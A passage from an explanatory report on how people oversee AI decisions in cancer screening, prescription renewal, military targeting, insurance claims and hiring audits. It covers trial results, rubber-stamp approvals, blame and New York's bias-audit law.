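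The second mistake is easier to see with numbers. Suppose one in ten patients like this one has pneumonia, odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. The odds rise to 4 to 9, a probability of 31 per cent. The AI then gives a warning that is also four times as common in people with pneumonia. If the warning were independent evidence, the odds would rise to 16 to 9, or 64 per cent. But if the AI was responding to the same shadow, the warning adds nothing and the probability stays at 31 per cent. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice will diagnose pneumonia in a patient who probably doesn't have it.

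Giving the AI too little weight is less harmful than double counting. Agarwal and colleagues show that if radiologists made only this first mistake, AI would still help them, though less than it could. Double counting can make them perform worse than they would without AI.

These radiologists relied on AI too little, while the mammogram readers readily followed its mistakes. Both findings can be true because radiologists can give AI too little weight overall and still follow it in cases where they shouldn't.

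Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's prediction and the cost of the radiologist's time to calculate whether a radiologist, the AI, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction should diagnose each patient. For most patients, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. Using both would have been best for many more patients if radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, so better training could change who should diagnose a patient.

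The choice between the AI alone and a person alone comes down to a simple comparison. The AI should take the case if

e_AI × C < e_person × C + T

where e is each one's chance of an error on this kind of case, C is the cost of an error and T is the cost of the person's time. If the AI is wrong in 2 per cent of such cases and the radiologist in 3 per cent, the AI should take them. If those figures are reversed, the AI should take them only if the radiologist's time is worth more than one-hundredth of the cost of an error. An average accuracy figure is not enough for this decision, because a program that is better overall may be worse for some kinds of patient.

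The experiment has an important limit. Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists. If those five shared a blind spot, their mistakes would count as correct answers.

GPT-4 and AMIE, working alone, also outperformed doctors who used them on written cases. Those comparisons favour the models in one respect, because someone had already examined the patient and decided which facts to write down. Given the results from Nigeria, doing best on written cases doesn't show that a model could replace the person who examines the patient.

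### One radiologist or two

A clinic can use AI to decide how much human attention each case gets. The largest randomised test of this is MASAI, a Swedish trial that assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, with two radiologists, or to screening with a program called Transpara. Transpara scored the risk of each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were 7.2 per cent of the total.

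*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists could see the risk score from the start. The researchers wanted them to look harder at high-risk images and be slower to recall women with low scores. The program also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks until the radiologist chose to see them. Radiologists were instructed to reveal them only after reading the images.

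The table combines those results with the trial's final results, from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and with interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years if there is no next round.

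| | With AI | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. This is the strongest evidence so far that a clinic can give most cases less human attention without worsening results.

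The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, which it narrowly did.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the women were assigned at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Chance aside, the remaining 65 must be cancers that standard screening would have found in a later round or that would never have caused trouble. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and the least aggressive in situ growths did not increase, which suggests that many were worth finding early. But the rise in sensitivity from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent does not prove this, because finding a harmless growth raises sensitivity as much as finding a deadly one.

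MASAI also tested the sorting, the visible scores and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the benefit. Radiologists remained important even for the highest scores. Their instructions were to recall women with the top 1 per cent of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 39 per cent of them. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening.

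### Can a program clear a scan alone?

At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI. Eisemann and colleagues used the German data to estimate what would happen if nobody read the scans that Vara tagged as normal. Radiologists would have 57 per cent less to read. The detection rate would still be 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, and the recall rate 15 per cent lower.

In the group that used the program, people recalled 1,905 women whose scans it had tagged normal, and 20 of them had cancer. If a clinic let the program clear these scans, it would miss one cancer for about every 94 healthy women spared a recall. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse the clinic considers a missed cancer than a false alarm.

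Careful readers might also have found more than the 20 cancers. Radiologists who used the program found cancer in about one in 7,700 of the scans tagged normal, while those who did not use it found cancer in about one in 4,300. The tag may have made the program's users less thorough, and they spent a median of only 16 seconds on these scans. But the numbers are small and the two groups had different readers, so the comparison only suggests that the tag had this effect.

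Other studies give some support to reading by AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* covers ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that compared several combinations of readers on the same women. AI alone detected 98 per cent as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI with one radiologist detected 104 per cent as many. Neither was statistically worse than two radiologists. ScreenTrustCAD also tested AI as a third reader that could send a scan to a panel after both radiologists had cleared it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than two radiologists without AI. Because the radiologists still read every scan, adding AI as a third reader doesn't save them time.

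Google's mammography program looked similarly strong on 115,973 past examinations from the British health service. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, it identified 54 per cent of the cancers, including those that appeared later, compared with 44 per cent for the first human reader. But when the researchers ran it at 12 working sites, without affecting anyone's care, the new images differed enough from the old ones that they had to reset its thresholds. If the program had been clearing women on its own, the wrong threshold could have sent women with cancer home or recalled healthy women until someone noticed.

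### Utah's automatic prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). The state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections.

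The AI system in Utah's pilot can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. It checks the patient's identity and looks for reasons the drug might be unsafe. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) adds that the pilot excludes high-risk drugs and sends uncertain cases to human clinicians.

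Physicians were due to review the system's output for the first 250 patients. Utah published results from the first five months while that phase was still under way, so the results do not show how the system performs without supervision. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and physicians agreed with those recommendations 91 per cent of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review.

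At those rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of those recommendations. Some disagreements may reflect preference, such as wanting to see the patient first, while others may involve danger to the patient. A regulator needs to know how many are of each kind before removing the physician. Rare dangers are hard to rule out with so few patients. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2 per cent.

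The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), considered whether the pilot should require access to health records from the patient's usual provider, and compared this with the information American clinicians normally have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair, since human renewals can also be hasty, but a system without the records may miss a new diagnosis that the patient forgets to mention.

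Some of the people responsible for medical licensing in Utah told Medical Economics that the pilot had blindsided them (*Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?*, 2026). The state's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the policy office about it in April. The state started the pilot with less expert criticism than it could have had.

### What warfare and hiring lack

Breast screening suits these designs because doctors can eventually find out whether a decision was right. A biopsy can confirm a cancer within weeks, and a cancer registry can reveal many of the missed cancers within a few years. An employer, by contrast, learns how the people it hires perform but usually nothing about those it rejects. After a strike, the military may be able to see that a truck is burning but not who was inside.

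Nobody can properly calibrate a program's confidence without knowing the outcomes. If a screening program gives 1,000 women a 5 per cent chance of cancer, a clinic can check whether about 50 of them have it. An employer can't do the same for applicants whom nobody interviewed. Test images can show whether a targeting program recognises a missile launcher, but an enemy can change the launcher's camouflage the next day, and the risk scores might then become unreliable when officers most need them.

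Employers already divide work by case when a program rejects low-ranked applicants and people read the rest. In the German study, radiologists still read the scans that AI would have cleared, so the researchers could estimate what would happen if AI cleared them alone. An employer that stops reading low-ranked applications can't make a similar estimate unless people still read a sample of them.

In hiring, a recruiter could rank the applicants first, and a program could then flag a few rejected ones for another five minutes of review. This is close to the German safety net, and a bad suggestion would waste only those five minutes. The main weakness is that a program trained on the employer's past choices may flag a rejection only when it differs from the company's past practice.

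The consequences of a second check vary more in war. If the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, a program could compare the officer's choice with recent images and the no-strike list, then warn the officer if a school has opened next door. A false alarm would require another drone flight. If the target is a mobile launcher, the same delay could let it escape or fire. Even then, a program that can only warn against strikes is much less dangerous to civilians than one that can propose them, provided officers don't treat the absence of a warning as proof that a strike is safe.

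The harm from an error also depends on which answer the program may give alone. In cancer screening, that answer would be the all-clear, and a mistaken one can leave a cancer untreated. In Utah, the program may renew a drug that a professional has already chosen, and uncertain cases go to a person. An employer could let a program advance applicants to an interview but not reject anyone, although people would still have to review a long list of applicants. A military could let software discard detections alone but require a person to examine every proposed strike. Analysts would then avoid looking at many pictures of ordinary trucks, but the software might discard a real launcher.

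## Does a final human approval prevent wrongful harm?

Officials who defend military AI usually promise that a person approves every strike. Representative Rob Wittman of the House Armed Services Committee said early in the Iran war that "there's never a situation where a human's not in the loop" when American forces use a weapon. The committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, said he did not have enough detail to know whether a person was always involved, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*.

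If Wittman is right, a person also approved the strikes that hit the wrong people. How well a final human approval prevents such strikes depends on what the approver could have known and whether the mistake had entered the pipeline long before the approval.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school was less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

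Sources differ on the death toll. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. *Minab School Strike* (Shrivastav) cites a Bloomberg investigation that counted more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Livingstone reports that UN and Iranian officials put the toll at 168 or more, and Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 adults.

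The US government had not directly accepted blame by early July, according to the Associated Press (2026), but there is strong evidence that an American missile hit the school. An American official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the military's initial investigation indicated this. Journalists also verified a video of a Tomahawk hitting the base next door.

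Most of what we know about why the school was a target comes from anonymous sources, whose accounts largely agree. People who described the preliminary findings to The New York Times for *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* said the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had coded the building as military when it passed the target to Central Command. Chennamkulath (2026), citing Bloomberg in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, reports that some analysts had noticed a playground and sports markings at the site, but nobody added this to the main targeting database. Kaine (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary that one analyst had reportedly raised concerns as early as 2019, yet the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

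If these accounts are right, the error was made at the information-gathering stage, years before the war, and several rounds of verification missed it. Repeated checks are much weaker when they all rely on the same record. If three reviewers each have an even chance of catching an error and work from separate evidence, all three will miss only one error in eight. But if they all use the same outdated database, they may all miss an error in it.

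### What could the last reviewers have seen?

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that people probably looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. Anyone who noticed something odd would normally have sent the images for closer analysis by computer vision, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

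But the reviewers could have found the school by checking sources outside the file. Albergotti notes that an internet search would have turned it up, and that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. If such a search takes ten minutes, checking the 1,000 targets that American forces hit on the first day would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour day for 21 people. Software could do much of this work. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

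A senior commander who approves hundreds of targets can't check each one and has to trust that someone below has done so. At Minab, the final approver may have known only that the building was on a list others had already accepted. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which places the fault with the whole organisation, not only with whoever gave the final order.

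Accounts differ on AI's role. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably a common human error, and Albergotti's sources also blamed human analysts. By September, officials familiar with the investigation listed heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems and compressed timelines among the failures, according to Chennamkulath. Both accounts could be true, because people may have created the wrong label and the faster process that AI made possible may have left less time to notice it.

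Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). MyJoyOnline reports that the head of its British business has said militaries decide how to use AI in targeting. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can compare images and search far more material than people can. That is plausible if someone has told the program to look for schools, but a program that starts from the Defense Intelligence Agency's label would repeat the error faster.

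The Pentagon could settle much of this by releasing its findings, but they were still secret on 26 November, according to O'Connor. Members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent said that an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command then held on to it. Lawmakers demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

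### A vehicle near a raid

The military had years to check the building in Minab, but the ground commander had very little time before the 2019 strike that maimed Barakat and killed his two companions in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven had detected their vehicle, which was only about 300 metres from the compound that American special forces were raiding.

Shabibi reports that most of the American surveillance was on the compound, which is why people had missed the vehicle. The commander may therefore have had few other views of the vehicle. If the three were labourers going home, as Barakat says, the error occurred at verification, when somebody had to work out who was in the vehicle. The commander's fear of an attack on the raiding force may have been reasonable, but the approval was still largely a guess about who was inside.

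Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. Before then, neither any lawyers Barakat had nor the journalists who prompted a second Pentagon review could have asked what the software had shown the commander.

### Approvals that take seconds

Approval can be even weaker when a person makes the same decision thousands of times. The best-known military example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected fighters. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham (2024), in the +972 Magazine investigation *'Lavender'*, that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. They said officers approved its general use about two weeks into the war, after a check of several hundred names found it about 90 per cent accurate.

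One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks. He said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Lavender's reported mistakes included police officers, relatives of fighters and people who shared a fighter's name. Most of these people would also be men, so the check would not have caught most of these errors. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were wrongly on the list.

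By the officers' account, the errors arose at two earlier stages, when the program generated the list of people and when commanders decided how many mistakes and bystander deaths to accept. Abraham's sources said commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior fighter in the first weeks. An approver with 20 seconds could not reconsider the list or the limits.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said it did not use AI to identify fighters or predict who was one, and called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts must examine each target independently to verify that an attack would comply with international law and the military's own rules. Abraham's sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect the records. But requiring an independent examination doesn't prove that one took place. Logs of how long analysts spent on each name,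 and how many they rejected, would be much better evidence.

Such records exist for Cigna, an American health insurer. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) obtained internal documents about its PXDX system for their ProPublica investigation, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The system checks whether a test or treatment is on Cigna's list of those it accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If it is not, a company doctor signs the denial.

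Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that they could reject 50 claims in about ten seconds without opening a patient's file.

Unlike the commander in Barisha, these doctors had access to the missing information. A doctor who had opened the file might have found a good reason for an unusual test. Any error occurred when Cigna decided which diagnoses justified which tests, and the doctor's signature added almost no protection against it.

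Cigna replied that the reporting was biased and incomplete. It said PXDX was simple sorting technology that did not use AI, and that it helped pay doctors faster. It also said the system did not deny anyone care because the reviews took place after treatment. The timing matters because a patient can still appeal against a bill. But when Cigna was considering adding one test to the system, its staff estimated that only about 5 per cent of patients would appeal. At that rate, errors that patients could reverse on appeal may still stand in about 95 per cent of cases.

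### Petrov and the Patriot crews

People near the end of a process sometimes prevent a disaster. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He told them it was a false alarm. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently triggered the warning.

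*I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut* (Hoffman, 1999), a Washington Post interview, reports Petrov's reasons. His training had led him to expect a massive first strike, and five missiles made no sense as the start of a nuclear war. The satellite system was also new, and he did not fully trust it. Soviet ground radar, separate from the satellites, had not confirmed the launches.

Petrov therefore had information that could show the machine was wrong, which the reviewers in Minab reportedly lacked. He also had the authority to reject its warning, but he was not the final approver. Soviet leaders would have decided whether to retaliate, and they might have doubted the warning too. Petrov's check at the verification stage mattered because his superiors would have had only minutes to judge the warning themselves.

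One success can't show how reliable people are in such a position. Petrov said he was far from certain, and another officer on duty that night might have passed on the warning. The crew of the *Vincennes* also overruled their equipment in 1988 and were wrong.

Human approval did not prevent the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. On 23 March, a Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as an enemy missile homing in on the battery's radar. The battery's crew had perhaps a minute to decide and little independent information. They believed they were under attack and fired, killing the jet's two airmen.

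On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist. Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, explains that a commander ordered the launchers to be readied but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers let it fire. A final approval might have saved this pilot if it had given the crew time to question the track.

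A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that operators of the largely automatic Patriot system had learned to trust its software. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but during the invasion Iraq launched only nine ballistic missile attacks, while the coalition made about 41,000 flights. At that ratio, a system that mistook one flight in 4,500 for a missile would have raised about as many false alarms as real ones. The board wanted operators to have more control over major actions, and with so few real missiles, they would usually have had time to use it.

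### Who takes the blame?

When a process fails, the person who approved the last step is easy to identify. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that this person often takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In this comparison, the operator takes the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

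One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water. The operators thought it had closed because a light in the control room had gone off, but the light going off meant only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, although the designers had given them a misleading display.

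The same could easily happen with AI. A company can sell a program that is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, require the customer to have a person approve every result, and then blame the reviewer for each failure. The reviewer may have had 20 seconds and no access to the evidence. Blaming the reviewer is unfair, and it makes another failure more likely because nobody has a reason to fix the program or the database.

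Elish's argument does not excuse everyone at the end of a process. A Cigna doctor could have opened a file or refused to sign without opening it. Someone who knowingly signs thousands of decisions unread bears part of the blame, and managers who expect that pace bear at least as much. The fairest rule is to blame people in proportion to what they could have found out and changed. For Minab, that would mean looking first at the people who maintained the database and handled the analyst's warning. Three of Kaine's seven questions to the defense secretary concern how the military handles such warnings.

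### Must somebody answer for a killing?

Several philosophers defend a final human approval even if it prevents no errors. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that a war can be just only if somebody is responsible for the deaths in it. If a weapon chooses its own targets, its programmers cannot predict which ones it will choose, its commander does not choose them, and nobody can punish the machine. Sparrow concludes that nobody would be responsible for the deaths it causes, so using it would be wrong.

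In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) bases his argument on the person who dies. He compares killing in war to a legal trial, where a human judge must consider the particular case before the state can impose a sentence. He argues that a decision to kill also requires a person who can understand the value of a human life and weigh whether to take it.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) reply to Sparrow that responsibility need not disappear. Bridge engineers accept a small, known risk of collapse, and we can hold them accountable if they exceed it. Similarly, a government could decide how reliable a weapon must be and answer for that standard. Supporters of autonomous weapons can also point out that artillery crews already fire at people they never see, so the requirement to consider each person would rule out much ordinary warfare.

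The reply works better against Sparrow than against Asaro. A minister can be answerable for an error rate even if no one thought about the man in the truck. People who believe he is owed this attention will not accept a more reliable machine as a substitute for it.

They should still say how many extra wrongful deaths they would accept to keep human approval. Suppose a machine acting alone kills the wrong person in one strike out of 1,000, and an officer who can overrule it raises this to two. Keeping the officer means one more innocent person dies for every 1,000 strikes. Many people might accept that, but probably not 50 more deaths. The civilians killed are also owed respect, and keeping an officer who makes more mistakes is a poor way to show it.

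If Asaro and Sparrow are right, an officer must do much more than sign off. For Asaro, the officer has to consider the person being targeted. For Sparrow, the officer has to have made the choice in a sense that makes blame fair. An officer who confirms in 20 seconds that a target is male does neither. So anyone who finds these arguments convincing should object to Lavender, as Abraham's sources describe it, almost as strongly as to a weapon that fires by itself.

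The case outside war is similar but weaker. Withdrawing treatment from a dying patient is irreversible, and relatives can reasonably expect to know which doctor made the decision. A late payment can be corrected, so a quick appeal to someone with the power to pay may serve the patient better than having a doctor sign the denial.

### Approving an action or aborting it

Some systems let a person abort an action instead of requiring the person to approve it. The two designs differ in how they handle cases that nobody reviews in time. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 strikes, 50 of them wrong, and the reviewers recognise 60 per cent of the wrong ones they examine. Assume for simplicity that they never reject a sound one.

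| Arrangement | Wrong strikes carried out | Sound strikes that never happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval or abort, reviewers examine all 1,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Approval, reviewers examine 500 | 10 | 475 |
| Abort, reviewers examine 500 | 35 | 0 |

When reviewers examine everything, the two arrangements give the same result. When they fall behind, a rule that requires approval protects civilians much better, but it also blocks half the sound strikes. Commanders are unlikely to accept that. They will press the reviewers to get through all 1,000, and if the hurry lowers the share of wrong strikes they recognise from 60 to 20 per cent, 40 wrong strikes will go ahead. That is more than would go ahead if reviewers only had the power to abort and carefully reviewed half the cases. A rule that requires approval therefore also needs to limit how many cases each person handles.

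A chance to abort after approval can add a further safeguard, because someone watching the target may learn something the approver didn't know, such as that children have arrived. This is useful for a slow drone or a cruise missile that can receive new instructions in flight. It would not have saved the Tornado, because a Patriot missile reaches its target within seconds. In Minab it could have helped only if somebody watching had recognised the building as a school.

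The analyst who reportedly doubted the Minab target in 2019 may have been better placed to prevent the strike than anyone involved on the day. Kaine asked what formal procedures exist for reviewing a target after an analyst raises a concern. A military could let any analyst suspend a fixed target until somebody has examined new images and recorded an answer. Some of those suspensions would be mistaken, but delaying a strike on a building that has stood in the same place for years would do very little harm.

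## Who checks the results afterwards, and what have hiring audits found?

Comparing many cases at the assessment stage can reveal biases that a recruiter looking at one application would miss. Hiring is the most public example because New York City has required employers since July 2023 to publish audits of certain tools that screen applicants.

### The impact ratio

Hiring audits usually report an impact ratio for each group of applicants. This is the share of the group that the tool selects, divided by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for the same job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8.

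Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treat a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence that a selection method works against that group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces many workplace discrimination laws, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", so a result just above or below the threshold does not settle whether the method discriminates.

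In a small group, one person can move the ratio across the threshold. The rules published with the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) contain a sample audit in which a tool selects 215 of 412 white men, the most-selected group, and 7 of 17 Native American women. The women's ratio is 0.79, but it would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of them.

A high ratio doesn't show that a tool selects applicants well, either. A useless program that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in large groups.

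For tools that score applicants, the city compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit ratio would be 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 15 men and five women, the women's ratio at the interview stage is 0.33.

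### A tool that passes and a process that fails

An applicant who gets past the tool still has to get past the recruiters. When an auditor compares the same two groups throughout, the ratios multiply:

overall ratio = tool's ratio × recruiters' ratio

The table shows what happens if the tool has a ratio of 0.9 and the recruiters who choose from its shortlist have a ratio of 0.8.

| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
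| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Got past the tool | 500 (50%) | 450 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Got past the recruiters | 100 (20% of 500) | 72 (16% of 450) | 0.80 |
| Whole process | 10% | 7.2% | 0.72 |

The whole process falls below 0.8, even though neither the tool nor the recruiters do. An auditor who examined only the tool would report 0.9, and the employer could truthfully say that its software satisfied the four-fifths rule.

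The overall ratio can also hide a problem with the tool. If the tool's ratio for women is 0.75 but recruiters favour women by 1.2 to 1, the overall ratio is 0.9. The employer could still be liable for the tool's results, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result is no defence for a test that unlawfully excluded people at an earlier stage. An employer therefore needs the ratio for each stage as well as for the whole process.

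Gerchick and colleagues add that many employers connect several automated tools, and that some applicants bypass them through informal channels. If a manager's friends skip the screening, an audit of the screening tool won't include them.

### What New York's audits contain

The auditor must be independent, which rules out anyone who helped develop the tool or has a financial interest in the employer or the supplier. The audit must give selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, and count the people whose sex or race is unknown. It may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The employer must post a summary on its website and may not use the tool if the latest audit is more than a year old.

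The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and go on using the tool, although the figure might help someone who sues. The fine for breaking the city's rules is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

Few employers seem to have posted audit reports or the required notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so it is impossible to tell whether an employer with no posted audit is breaking the law or is not subject to it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

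Gerchick and colleagues searched for about 18 months and found 116 audits, published in 44 reports. These included audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants. Some employers or auditors replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address, so readers could check whether a tool had improved only if they had saved the previous year's audit.

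Of the audits, 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. Wright and colleagues counted ratios rather than audits, and found that 96 per cent of those in their sample were above 0.8. Their sample had 386 ratios in 13 reports, or about 30 per report, so even when few ratios are low, a large share of audits can contain at least one.

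### Applicants of unknown race and invented applicants

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and 83 per cent of the audits lacked this information for some of the people the tool had assessed. Several lacked it for far more people than they had it for. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with missing information belonged to a single group. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate lies between

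s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

The city's sample audit shows how wide this range can be. The tool in that audit selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84, but it also assessed 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 170 / 640, or 27 per cent, and the ratio would be 0.51. If it had selected all 250 instead, the ratio would be 1.27.

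Both extremes are very unlikely. But under this assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios in the real audits that gave enough information could have been below 0.8. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure was 28 per cent. Even then, a reported ratio slightly above 0.8 is weak evidence that a tool treats groups alike.

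About one audit report in six used test data instead of records from real applicants, which the city allows when there are too few real records. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores give ratios near 1 whatever the tool does, so that audit could hardly have found a problem.

Even when an audit uses real records, the auditor can combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. If one company sets a much higher cut-off than the others, the combined ratio may be a poor guide to the results for that company's applicants.

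### Who checks the auditors?

New York City's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective" in a review published in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Timko and Schmidt summarise the review in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI, a consultancy that conducts bias audits itself. The department had examined 32 companies and found very little wrong. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality and auditor independence. All 32 had published an audit, so this check could not show how many employers had ignored the law altogether.

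The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, but it received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Only three of the 12 test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's public helpline reached the right place. In one call, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer. Better call routing would only partly help because, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reprinted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants often don't know that an AI tool has screened them.

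The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints better and review published audits more carefully, but it did not agree to search for violations without a complaint or to fully investigate every violation the Comptroller had identified. An employer that publishes a poor audit may therefore face more scrutiny than one that publishes nothing.

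Law firms and consultants expected stricter enforcement in 2026, though they also sell advice to employers worried about it. A lawsuit could reveal more, because a court can order a company to hand over records that the public never sees. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

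### Sending matched CVs to language models

Researchers can test a model for bias without an employer's records. They write two CVs that are the same except for the name, then see whether the model treats them differently. Economists have long tested human recruiters this way. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with typically white names got 50 per cent more callbacks than those with typically Black names, an impact ratio of about 0.67.

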